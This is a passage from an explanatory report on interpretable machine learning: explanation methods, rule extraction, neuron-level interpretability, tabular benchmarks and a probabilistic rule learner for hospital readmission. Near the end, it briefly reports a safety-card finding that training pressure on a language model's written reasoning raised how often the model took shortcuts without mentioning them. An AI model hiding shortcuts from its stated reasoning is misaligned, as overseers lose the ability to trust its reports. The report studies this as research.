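|---|---|---|
| LIME, all copies equal | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| LIME, nearest copies only | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| SHAP | 0.275 | 0.125 |

All of these numbers are correct by their own definitions, and under each definition the earlier admission mattered more. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that popular methods often disagree even about which features matter most, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them.

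Some explanations barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the important parts of a picture. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, erasing what it had learned, and compared the highlighted pictures before and after. Some methods produced nearly the same picture, much as a program that only traces edges would. The test did not cover LIME or SHAP, but it shows that an explanation can look sensible without describing the model.

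A dishonest developer can also exploit the unrealistic records that LIME and SHAP create. Slack and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by building a model that judged real defendants by race alone. A second component recognised artificial records and sent them to a harmless model that used an unrelated feature. Most of the records LIME tested went to the harmless model, so LIME reported the unrelated feature as the important one. SHAP was harder to fool, but the attack worked on it too. Regulators who receive explanations from a company have reason to worry about this attack, but it is of little concern to a hospital that honestly explains its own network.

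### Rudin's case for readable models

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining a black box after training is a mistake when a decision can seriously harm someone. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the black box. If it doesn't match, it is wrong about some cases, and the user can't tell which. For example, if an explanation is right for 90 per cent of patients, the other 10 per cent get a false one.

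Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age in a way that ProPublica's model could not represent, so the apparent effect of race could be an artefact of that model, and nobody outside the company could check. Rudin contrasts COMPAS with a short rule list from CORELS that uses age, sex and prior offences and predicts about as accurately.

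The argument also depends on Rudin's claim that, for data with meaningful features such as patient records, a careful search will usually find a readable model that is as accurate as a black box. For images, Rudin suggests networks that compare parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures, so that a person can see the comparison.

Some philosophers think readability gets too much weight. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On this view, a hospital should test a network's accuracy carefully, as it would test a drug, and not reject a more accurate model because nobody can explain it. The comparison is partly right, but a trial of the network in one hospital gives little evidence of how it will perform in another where the records contain different artefacts,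 like the headers in the newsgroup posts.

A more practical reply is that partial explanations can help developers find faults, even if they can't show that no faults remain. LIME's formula did not have to match the newsgroup classifier perfectly to expose the classifier's reliance on "Posting". A readable model also doesn't guarantee that people will find its faults, as the experiments with apartment prices showed. Rudin's argument is strongest where a readable model is about as accurate as an unreadable one and the person affected is entitled to the actual reason.

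### Rules that imitate a network

LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time. To explain the whole network, a program can train a readable surrogate model to imitate it. Craven and Shavlik (1996) presented TREPAN, the best-known early program of this kind, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

TREPAN builds a decision tree from examples labelled by the trained network. An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples to work with as the tree grows, because each question divides them further. TREPAN can generate new examples that meet the conditions on a path and use the network to label them. At each step, it extends the branch where it expects the greatest improvement in agreement with the network. Its questions can take the form "at least two of these three conditions", which makes the tree shorter but each question harder to read. Craven and Shavlik measured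 the tree's fidelity, the share of test examples that the tree and the network label the same way.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses evolution instead. The program starts with 100 rule sets and changes them over 200 generations by recombining rules from different sets and altering conditions at random. Sets that agree with the network more often are more likely to survive. The conditions compare a measurement with a threshold or with another measurement, and can include multiplication and powers. When several rules apply, the program adds up their coefficients for each class and picks the class with the highest total. When no rule applies, it uses a default rule.

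The researchers tested the method on three medical datasets, covering breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained a small network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons on patients whose measurements were all in the middle 80, 90 or 95 per cent of the range. They then tested it on other patients from this middle range and on patients with extreme measurements. For comparison, they used an earlier program, EVOTER, to evolve rules directly from the data. The table gives each model's average accuracy over ten runs.

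| Dataset and middle share | Network, middle | NeuroRule, middle | Network, extreme | NeuroRule, extreme | EVOTER, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 90.9% | 89.2% |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 88.7% | 93.8% | 90.8% |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 92.5% | 89.9% | 98.7% | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| Heart disease, 80% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 77.7% | 82.9% | 84.2% |
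| Heart disease, 90% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Heart disease, 95% | 90.2% | 88.6% | 71.9% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Diabetes, 80% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 67.9% |
| Diabetes, 90% | 72.6% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 68.8% |
| Diabetes, 95% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.7% | 70.8% | 70.5% |

On familiar data, the network was more accurate than NeuroRule's rules in eight of the nine comparisons, by up to 5.3 percentage points. On extreme patients, the rules were more accurate in seven of the nine, and averaged 82.5 per cent against the network's 77.5. The rules' advantage was large for heart disease and for one of the breast cancer splits, but under one point for diabetes. The extreme patients came from the same datasets as the others, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the rules would be in a different hospital.

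Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules are too simple to capture accidental patterns, and that the network helps by smoothing out errors in the original labels. The first explanation fits the results better, because EVOTER averaged 81.0 per cent on extreme patients without using the network. Most of the advantage therefore came from using rules.

A second experiment supports this even more clearly. NeuroRule's rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions without a limit on length, and between 1.5 and 13.9 when the program also rewarded short sets, with little change in accuracy. But EVOTER's short rule sets did just as well on extreme patients, averaging 82.8 per cent against NeuroRule's 82.6. For these datasets, a hospital that wanted short rules could have skipped the network, as Rudin recommends.

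### Agreement with the network and accuracy about patients

Kodavanti and colleagues select rules for their agreement with the network but report accuracy, and a surrogate can do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other.

In the first row of the table, the network classified 75.9 per cent of extreme breast cancer patients correctly and the rules 90.9 per cent. They must therefore have disagreed on at least 15 per cent of the patients, and on 33 per cent if they never got the same patient wrong. For all of these patients, the rules would give a reason for a prediction that the network did not make. The rules are therefore a poor explanation of the network, though they may well be a better model of breast cancer.

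Similar accuracy doesn't prove agreement either. On familiar diabetes patients in the 80 per cent split, the network scored 74.9 per cent and the rules 72.0, which is compatible with any level of agreement from 47 to 97 per cent. The rules' accuracy and their agreement with the network are the same measure only when the network makes no mistakes, as on the familiar breast cancer patients in the first row.

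The third experiment tested what happens when the original patient records are no longer available. The program generated random patients within the known range of each measurement and had the network classify them. The resulting rules were less accurate on familiar patients in all nine comparisons, by up to 7.5 points. Kodavanti and colleagues think the network behaves unreliably where it had few training examples, and that the rules copied this behaviour. If so, the less accurate rules may have described the network more faithfully.

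Even perfect agreement on real patients wouldn't show that the surrogate uses the same facts as the network. If every patient who lives alone has also left the emergency contact blank, a rule about the blank contact would imitate a network that uses "lives alone". The two would disagree if someone entered a neighbour's phone number for one of these patients. Surrogates are therefore most useful when the hospital means to replace the network with the rules, because it can then test the rules on their own merits.

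### What individual neurons do

A third approach is to examine the network's internal parts. Researchers have done most of this work on image models and on transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process each token separately.

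For a long time, individual neurons seemed a poor basis for explaining a network, because one neuron could respond to unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. As with other surrogates, the second model may not match the first.

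In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this pessimism was mostly mistaken. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original evidence for superposition. In the essay, Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in that image model to flaws in its design. With ordinary improvements to the design and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

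For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs make sense given how they developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

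Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still do unrelated things on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, though most of these represent something related to the fact.

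A description of a neuron needs testing just as a surrogate does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write descriptions and tested them with another model. Given only a description, that model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have undone. The descriptions clearly capture something real about the neurons' behaviour, but they are less exact than a rule's premise, from which Nikita can determine exactly which patients the rule covers.

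The number of neurons is a bigger obstacle. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Nobody could read that many descriptions to understand one word of output, even if every description were perfect. Researchers can look for the few neurons that matter most to a particular question, but they then need evidence that they haven't left out anything important.

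### Rules inside attention layers

Some of what a transformer does can also be written as rules. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted such rules from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Their rules predict when a feature, a pattern that a sparse autoencoder has identified in the output of an attention layer, will be active. They found three types:

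- A skip-gram rule has the form "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". It activates a feature when one item appears somewhere before another.
- An absence rule suppresses a feature. One feature responds to "://" followed later by "com", as in a web address, but the word "twitter" in the text weakens the response.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature responds more strongly when "games" appears several times.

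To find the rules, the program uses the network's weights to pick the 100 earlier items that promote a feature most. For each of these, it picks the 100 current items that attend to it most. It then ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs by their estimated influence. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, but the fit was worse in higher layers, which use the output of lower ones.

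The absence rules matter because people usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it. From such texts, a reader would never learn that "twitter" suppresses the feature, just as Nikita can't tell from the premise A → R that a stronger law can overrule it. To check that the effect was real, Friedman and colleagues added a suppressing word to texts one to four times, and the feature became weaker with each copy. They give inconsistent figures for how common these exceptions are, ranging from over a quarter of features to a majority.

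These rules are still much harder to use than a set of laws about patients. A single feature may need 100 rules, and the meaning of the feature itself remains informal. The method also covers only attention layers and treats each attention head (one of the parallel units in such a layer) separately.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a rule and looks for the parts of the network that carry it out. The task is to continue patterns such as "cat, dog, cat" (ABA) or "cat, dog, dog" (ABB) with new words. One group of attention heads works out each word's position in the pattern, a second predicts the next position, and a third retrieves the word for that position. The heads mostly attended to the words expected under this account. For this small task, the network uses something close to an explicit rule with variables, which it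 learned during training.

### How far the label "black box" still applies

Whether the label fits a network depends partly on the network's size. Nikita could list the hospital network's output for all eight possible patients, but with 50 yes-or-no features the hospital would have to rely on samples or surrogates.

Researchers can now interpret some of the parameters of large language models. They can say what many neurons respond to, predict their behaviour and change it, but they can't yet give a complete and readable account of why a model produced a particular answer. A language model can write out its reasoning, but this may leave out what matters. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that applied training pressure directly to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model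 took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Demin and Ponomaryov's contrast between readable laws and black boxes therefore holds better for whole models than for their parts. Cammarata, Shone and Dunlap, and Tigges and colleagues studied image and language models, so the findings about neurons may weaken the contrast less for the small networks that compete with PLD on patient records. A hospital would still have to check whether a neuron in a readmission network represents, for example, "frail patient who lives alone".

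## Accuracy compared with neural networks

On tables with meaningful columns, like the hospital's, the best rule learners of 2026 make a few more mistakes per hundred cases than the best unreadable models. The difference is larger if the rule set must be short enough for someone to read in full, because short rule sets are usually less accurate than long ones. Rules hardly work on raw images and sound until another model has turned the data into meaningful predicates.

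### Readable models on thirty tables

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared their rule learner, FERL, with other interpretable methods and three that are not interpretable in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (August 2026). They used 30 classification datasets with up to 19,020 records and 64 features.

FERL grows a decision tree with gradual cut-offs. It finds the best cut-off in many random resamples of the data, takes the median θ, and uses the spread of the cut-offs to set the half-width h of a transition band. A value x then meets the condition "low" to the degree

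μ(x) = min(1, max(0, (θ + h − x) ÷ 2h))

If θ is five medicines and h is 1, a patient on four medicines meets the condition fully, a patient on five meets it by half, and a patient on six doesn't meet it.

Suppose one rule gives patients on few medicines a readmission rate of 0.10, and another gives patients on many medicines a rate of 0.60. A patient on five medicines activates each rule at half strength. FERL counts the inactive half of each rule as "undecided" and combines the two rules with a formula called Dempster's rule, which gives 0.22 for readmission, 0.49 for no readmission and 0.29 undecided. Since the two classes differ by less than the undecided share, FERL reports both and leaves the decision to Nikita.

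The table shows average accuracy and the average number of rules (for trees, the number of leaves).

| Method | Accuracy | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.6% | unreadable |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 85.6% | unreadable |
| Evidential neural network | 84.7% | unreadable |
| FERL-deep | 83.2% | 143 |
| Logistic regression | 81.1% | one weight per feature |
| FIGS (a sum of small trees) | 80.6% | 28 |
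| CART (a single decision tree) | 79.8% | 175 |
| NeuRules | 79.3% | 19 |
| FERL-medium | 79.2% | 43 |
| Fuzzy-UCS | 78.6% | 1,483 |
| Rule-based Representation Learner | 78.0% | 201 |
| FERL-compact | 77.8% | 6 |

FERL-deep made about 15 more mistakes per 1,000 cases than the neural network and 34 more than the random forest. But hardly anyone would read its 143 rules, several of which can be partly active at once. FERL-compact has six rules that are easy to read, but it made about 69 more mistakes per 1,000 cases than the network.

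Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez report an average gain of 2.6 points over the second-best method, but by that they mean FIGS, the next-best tree or rule learner. Logistic regression was only 2.1 points behind FERL-deep, and that difference was not statistically significant.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On "banana", where two curved clusters interlock, FERL-deep scored 89.8 per cent and logistic regression 57.1. On "twonorm", where a single slanted boundary separates the classes in 20 dimensions, logistic regression scored 97.7 per cent and FERL-deep 85.8. Each rule condition tests one feature at a time, so rules can only approximate a slanted boundary in small steps. Logistic regression also scored 5.6 points higher on a heart disease dataset.

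### Training rules like a network

More rules don't guarantee more accuracy. The Rule-based Representation Learner and Fuzzy-UCS had far more rules than NeuRules and were slightly less accurate.

The Rule-based Representation Learner is the network of "and" and "or" units that hid the rules of tic-tac-toe behind numerical weights. Perreault and colleagues designed their Neural Logic Networks to learn sparser rules than this predecessor. Apart from a term for unobserved causes, the output of an "and" unit in such a network is

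(1 − w₁(1 − c₁)) × (1 − w₂(1 − c₂)) × …

where cᵢ is the probability that input i is true and wᵢ is the probability that the unit requires it. With weights of 1 for A and L and 0 for M, the output is 1 for patients who have both A and L, and 0 for everyone else. A negative weight means that the unit requires the opposite of the input. The output changes smoothly with the weights, so a program can train the network by small corrections, then simplify it and write out the rules.

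Rules and neural networks therefore differ partly in how they store the result. A network can be readable if its designers restrict what its units may compute, but it must then fit the data within those restrictions.

### Pretrained networks for tables

The neural network in the FERL comparison learned each dataset from scratch, but the most accurate networks for tables are now pretrained. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, September 2026) presents the newest version of TabPFN, a line of pretrained networks from the company Prior Labs.

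A network of this kind learns in advance to predict from tables in general. For the original TabPFN, a program generated artificial tables from random chains of cause and effect, hid some of the outcomes and trained the network to fill them in. The hospital would enter data on its past patients, including their outcomes, and on a new patient whose outcome is unknown. The network compares the new patient with the old ones and returns a probability, without changing its weights. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million weights and accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 features.

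TabArena is a public benchmark for comparing such networks with other methods. According to *TabPFN-2.5* (Prior Labs team, 2025), the organisers chose 51 of 1,053 candidate datasets to represent real-world tables. TabArena ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten out of eleven comparisons. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the complete October 2026 ranking of 99 entries. The last column below shows how much the error would fall, on average, if the user switched to the best method for each dataset.

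| Method | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular (pretrained network) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained network) | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| RealMLP (network trained on each table) | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM (readable) | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model (readable) | 988 | 33.8% |

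RealMLP, LightGBM, EBM and the linear model are each an average of several tuned versions. EBM adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for some pairs of features, so a doctor can see from the age curve how predicted risk changes with age. From the Elo ratings, we expect TabPFN-3.5 to beat EBM in about 97 per cent of comparisons, and LightGBM to beat EBM in about 71 per cent. Elo counts narrow and large wins equally, but the last column shows that the differences in error are also substantial.

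The TabArena ranking includes no rule-set learner, so the accuracy lost by using rules has to be estimated indirectly. FERL-deep was 2.4 points less accurate than boosted trees in the FERL comparison, and boosted trees are now well behind the pretrained networks on TabArena. The gap between rules and the best networks is therefore probably now larger than the 1.5 points in the FERL comparison, though the two benchmarks use different datasets.

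Pretrained networks also improve quickly. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first in its makers' comparison in September, but by October it was behind Kumo Tabular and LimiX-2. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that the largest Kumo model ranked first on eight benchmarks.

The advantage is smaller when the new cases differ from the old ones. BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, includes tests on later time periods and on groups absent from the training data, such as patients at a new hospital. Cheng and colleagues' ratings imply that TabPFN-3.5 would beat tuned LightGBM on about 79 per cent of comparisons in BeyondArena, against 93 per cent in TabArena. Jäger and colleagues found that ordinary networks tuned for each dataset still did best on new groups, later periods and large tables, although TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives once they left out tables with more than 100,000 rows. A simple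 model might lose less accuracy under such changes, as NeuroRule's rules did on extreme patients, but BeyondArena doesn't include rule learners either.

### How much depth tables need

Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested eight pretrained networks on 171 datasets. When they replaced half of each network's processing blocks with a linear map, the median loss in ROC-AUC was at most 0.002. Most of these datasets evidently don't need a long series of complicated computations, although the shortened networks are still unreadable.

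When reduced to one block, six of the networks lost the most accuracy on average on monks-2, a dataset whose outcome follows a logical rule. An object belongs to the class if exactly two of its six attributes have their first value. This can be stated in one sentence, but a rule set needs 15 rules to express it, one for each pair of attributes, with six conditions in each. A logical pattern can be hard for both short rule sets and shallow networks, so a rule learner won't necessarily find a short description of a pattern just because it is logical.

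### Rules taken from boosted trees

The Prior Labs team offers a program that converts TabPFN-2.5 into a small network or an ensemble of trees for a given dataset, while keeping most of its accuracy. The team suggests it for companies that need an interpretable kind of model. But an ensemble of trees is readable only in principle. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) gives an example in which 500 boosted trees amount to 32,000 rules.

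They use such an ensemble as a source of good candidate rules. The method has three steps:

1. It trains the ensemble on the data in the usual way.
2. It treats every path from the top of a tree to any point inside it as a candidate rule. A path can end early, which gives a shorter rule.
3. It chooses at most K rules and gives each one a weight, so that the weighted sum predicts the outcomes as well as possible.

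In the third step, the program minimises

½ Σ (y − Σ wᵢrᵢ(x))² + (1 ÷ 2γ) Σ wᵢ²

where y is a person's actual outcome and wᵢ is the weight of rule i. The term rᵢ(x) is the average outcome among the people the rule covers if it applies to person x, and 0 otherwise. The last term discourages large weights, and γ controls how strongly. The program can't select both a path and a longer path that continues it.

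Unlike NeuroRule, this program fits the rules to the real outcomes, so their predictions can differ from the ensemble's and may correct some of its errors.

The example task is to predict household income from a survey of 4,000 people with 15,000 variables. The measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variation in income that a model accounts for in new data.

| Model | Rules | R² |
|---|---|---|
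| Single decision tree | 4 | 0.28 |
| Boosted ensemble | 32,000 | 0.55 |
| Rules extracted from the ensemble | 10 | 0.50 |

Ten rules kept about nine tenths of the ensemble's R². The single tree had only four rules, so this example doesn't show that extraction is better at equal size. But Liu and colleagues report that, in their wider experiments, extracted rules consistently did better than readable tree-based models learned directly from the data. An ordinary tree learner fixes its first split and builds all later splits below it, while the extraction program can choose among thousands of finished rules.

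The result is harder to read than a PLD prediction because several of the ten rules can apply to the same person, and the reader has to add up their contributions. Adding at most ten numbers is still much easier than reading the ensemble.

### Many models that are almost equally good

Rudin's claim that a careful search will often find an accurate readable model rests on an argument about how many good models there are. The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which several witnesses describe the same event differently. The Rashomon set contains every model f, within some family of models, for which

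error(f) ≤ lowest error in the family + ε

where ε is a small loss of accuracy that the user would accept. If this set is large and varied, at least one of its members may be simple.

In the hospital table, A, L and M define eight kinds of patient, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to predict "readmitted" or "not readmitted" for each kind. The best model predicts readmission only for patients with both A and L, and makes 180 errors on the 1,000 patients. Two other models, one that also requires M and one that also requires its absence, make 190 errors each. With ε = 0.01, the Rashomon set contains these three models, and the simplest is A, L → R.

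In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) suggest checking whether several different machine-learning methods reach similar accuracy on a dataset. If they do, the dataset's Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth searching for a simple model. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova and colleagues, 2023) argues that noisy outcomes make large Rashomon sets more likely. Readmission is a noisy outcome because it depends on many events that hospitals don't record.

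The FERL results fit this argument fairly well. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez list the accuracy of four readable models (FERL-deep, FERL-medium, FIGS and logistic regression) on each of 30 datasets. FERL-medium was within two points of the best of the four on seven datasets, all about health or credit. On the Pima diabetes data, for example, it scored 74.5 per cent, and the best of the four scored 76.3. But it was 4.6 points behind on German Credit and 6.6 points behind on the heart disease data. A random forest might have done better than all four.

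The argument makes it likely, but not certain, that a good simple model exists. A large Rashomon set can consist entirely of complicated models, and finding the best short rule set is computationally hard even if a good one exists. The choice of model family also matters, because the best small tree may be much worse than a pretrained network. Methods clearly differ in performance on TabArena, so by Semenova and colleagues' check, many of its tables may have no simple model that matches the best network.

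Models in the Rashomon set can also disagree about individuals. The best model predicts that Oleg, who takes many medicines, will return, while the model that requires M to be absent predicts that he won't. Their overall accuracy differs by only one point, which does little to help the hospital explain to Oleg why it chose one model over the other.

### Images, sound and text

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If PLD split each at its median, it would have 301,056 predicates and about 45 billion pairs to test. The resulting rules would also be useless, because a premise such as "pixel 70,412 is bright" means nothing to a reader, and moving the camera slightly can make it false without changing what the picture shows. Sound has the same problem, since a single sample of a recording contains almost no information about the spoken word.

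Text is easier for rule learning because words already have meanings. A rule can test whether a doctor's note contains "alone", but it would treat "lives alone" and "does not live alone" the same.

A concept bottleneck model classifies a picture in two steps. First, a neural network estimates whether the picture has certain named properties, such as a yellow breast or webbed feet. A readable model then classifies the picture using only those estimates. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested this approach on photographs of birds and other animals, giving each readable model the same estimates.

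| Task | FERL-deep | CART | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with as few concepts as FERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bird species | 86.3% | 85.6% | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| 200 bird species | 65.2% | 64.8% | 70.7% | 58.1% |
| 50 kinds of animal | 94.9% | 94.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

The rules were about one point less accurate than neural networks on the easiest task and more than five points less accurate on the hardest. On the bird tasks, logistic regression was more accurate than the rules only because it used many concepts at once. When the researchers limited it to the number of concepts FERL used, it did much worse than the rules.

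The predicates also have to be accurate. Before the researchers corrected the network's probabilities using held-out data, FERL's accuracy on the 20 bird species was only 77.7 per cent. People can read the rules but not the network that detects a yellow breast. They can check its output by looking at the bird, but a property such as "abnormal heart rhythm" is harder to check.

Someone normally has to choose the concepts and label many pictures with them, but language models can do part of this work. In *Language in a Bottleneck* (2023), Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues had GPT-3 write phrases describing each class, selected a varied and informative set, and used a second model to score how well each phrase matched a picture. With one training picture per class, their system was 11.7 per cent more accurate than an uninterpretable linear classifier on the same image features, and with more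 pictures the two were comparable. But a phrase may not describe what its score measures. The score for "webbed feet" might depend on water in the background, and the explanation from a rule that used it would then be false.

A language model could also read the hospital's notes and fill in a missing column such as "lives alone". Suppose it mislabels one in ten of the patients who live alone and one in ten of those who don't. Of the 300 patients with an earlier admission, it would mark 110 as living alone, including 20 who don't. Sixty of the 110 returned, so the probability of A, L → R would fall from 0.60 to 0.55. The rule's wording would stay the same, but the rule would now describe the patients the language model marked as living alone.

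### How accurate PLD is

Nobody appears to have published a large independent benchmark of PLD. It is missing from the TabArena ranking and the FERL comparison, and Firsov's tests of its predecessor were neither independent nor recent. We therefore don't know how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing PLD over a current network.

Demin and Ponomaryov's advice against using PLD on images, audio and video is clearly right unless another model supplies the predicates. Their warning about continuous features also makes sense for much smaller tables. The banana dataset has only two features, but if PLD split each into four ranges, as they suggest, it would have to approximate two interlocking curves with 16 rectangles.

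The recommendation of PLD for data with mostly yes-or-no or categorical features is plausible but largely untested against current methods. A hospital with such data could easily test it by holding back some of its records and comparing PLD with TabPFN-3.5 on them. On TabArena, TabPFN-3.5 typically needed about two seconds to process 1,000 training records. If PLD's laws were nearly as accurate as the network, the hospital would lose little accuracy by using them. If the network did much better, the laws would be missing something in the records, perhaps because a cut-off was badly placed or the search never reached a useful combination of predicates.

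## Adding certain and uncertain expert rules to learned laws

PLD learns from the hospital's records, but a doctor may know things that the records don't show. Demin and Ponomaryov let a specialist add such knowledge as rules with probability 1 or lower. They do not say whether the program should add these rules before or after it searches for laws, or what it should do when a rule conflicts with the data. The hospital table shows why both questions matter. A doctor can also influence the model before writing any rules, by helping to choose the predicates.

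### Choosing the predicates

The program can learn only what its predicates express, so Demin and Ponomaryov let users build complex predicates out of simple ones, such as "has children or has a brother". A predicate can also refer to other objects. For example, "has a brother" is true of a person if the data list anyone as that person's brother.

A well-chosen predicate can help the search find laws it would otherwise miss. With a search depth of 1, PLD found no laws about the medicines S and T, because readmission depended on whether a patient took exactly one of them. A pharmacist who knows that the two medicines have the same effect can define the predicate E, "takes exactly one of S and T". The readmission rate is 0.10 among the 200 patients with E and 0.50 among the 200 without it, so PLD finds the law ¬E → R in its first step. Similarly, a doctor can divide blood potassium into low,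 normal and high, whereas a split at the median might miss the danger at both ends.

This is probably the safest way to add knowledge, because the data still determine every probability. If the pharmacist is wrong about the medicines, the new predicate will most likely fail the significance test, and the only effect will be a slightly larger search. Leaving out an important predicate is worse, because readers can't tell from the finished laws that it is missing.

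Some programs invent predicates, but these have no meaningful names. In *Scalable, probabilistic, and explainable Machine Learning*, Gentili used language models to suggest names from the rules. A doctor would still have to check that each name fits.

### Predicates from an ontology

An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of objects in some field, their properties and the links between them. Gavrilin and Mantsivoda (2025), in *Object Ontologies as a Priori Models for Logical-Probabilistic Machine Learning*, use one to generate predicates for a method with essentially the same definition of a law as PLD. In their ontology, each class of objects has named fields, and each field has a rule about how many values it can hold, such as exactly one or at least one. The method has four steps:

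1. The user writes formulas about an object x, such as "x's age is at least 16 and below 25".
2. The program evaluates every formula for every object and stores the answers in a table of ones and zeros.
3. It searches the table for laws.
4. It translates the laws back into the terms of the ontology, and can print them as ordinary sentences.

Their example describes people with ten formulas: three for hair colour, four for age range and three for occupation. The laws are invented for illustration.

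| Law | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 16 → student | 0.98 |
| Green hair, aged 16 to 24 → not a scientist | 0.95 |
| Aged 50 or over → no green hair | 0.999 |

The ontology gives each predicate a precise meaning that other software can share. Users can also narrow the search by choosing which formulas and objects to include. But they still have to decide which formulas are worth writing, and some of the resulting laws will be trivial. For example, "under 16 → not aged 50 or over" has probability 1 and meets the definition of a law simply because a person has only one age. A program could use the ontology to filter out such laws, although Gavrilin and Mantsivoda do not describe a filter.

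They also require every law to reach a minimum probability, and argue that a rule with a probability of 0.1 shows a very weak dependence at best. This is wrong for rare outcomes, because a symptom that raises the chance of a disease from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 is very informative. A hospital would therefore need a different minimum for each conclusion.

Vityaev and Mantsivoda (2025), in *Don't Forget Imagination!*, describe the same combination as two separate stores of knowledge. One holds definite facts, for example that Ann is 15 and has green hair. The other holds general rules, whose certainty can vary. This separation lets an expert correct a fact about Ann without rewriting a rule about everybody.

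### Certain rules

The rule that a patient who died in hospital will not be readmitted is true by definition. It is worth adding even if the records contain few deaths, and it can reveal errors in the data, such as an admission dated after the patient's death.

Adding a rule as certain is dangerous when it is only a generalisation from experience. Suppose a doctor believes that patients who move to a nursing home (N) never return (R), because the home has its own medical staff, and adds N → ¬R with probability 1. The home then loses its medical staff, and 30 of the next 100 such patients return. PLD still predicts with probability 1 that each patient from the home will not return.

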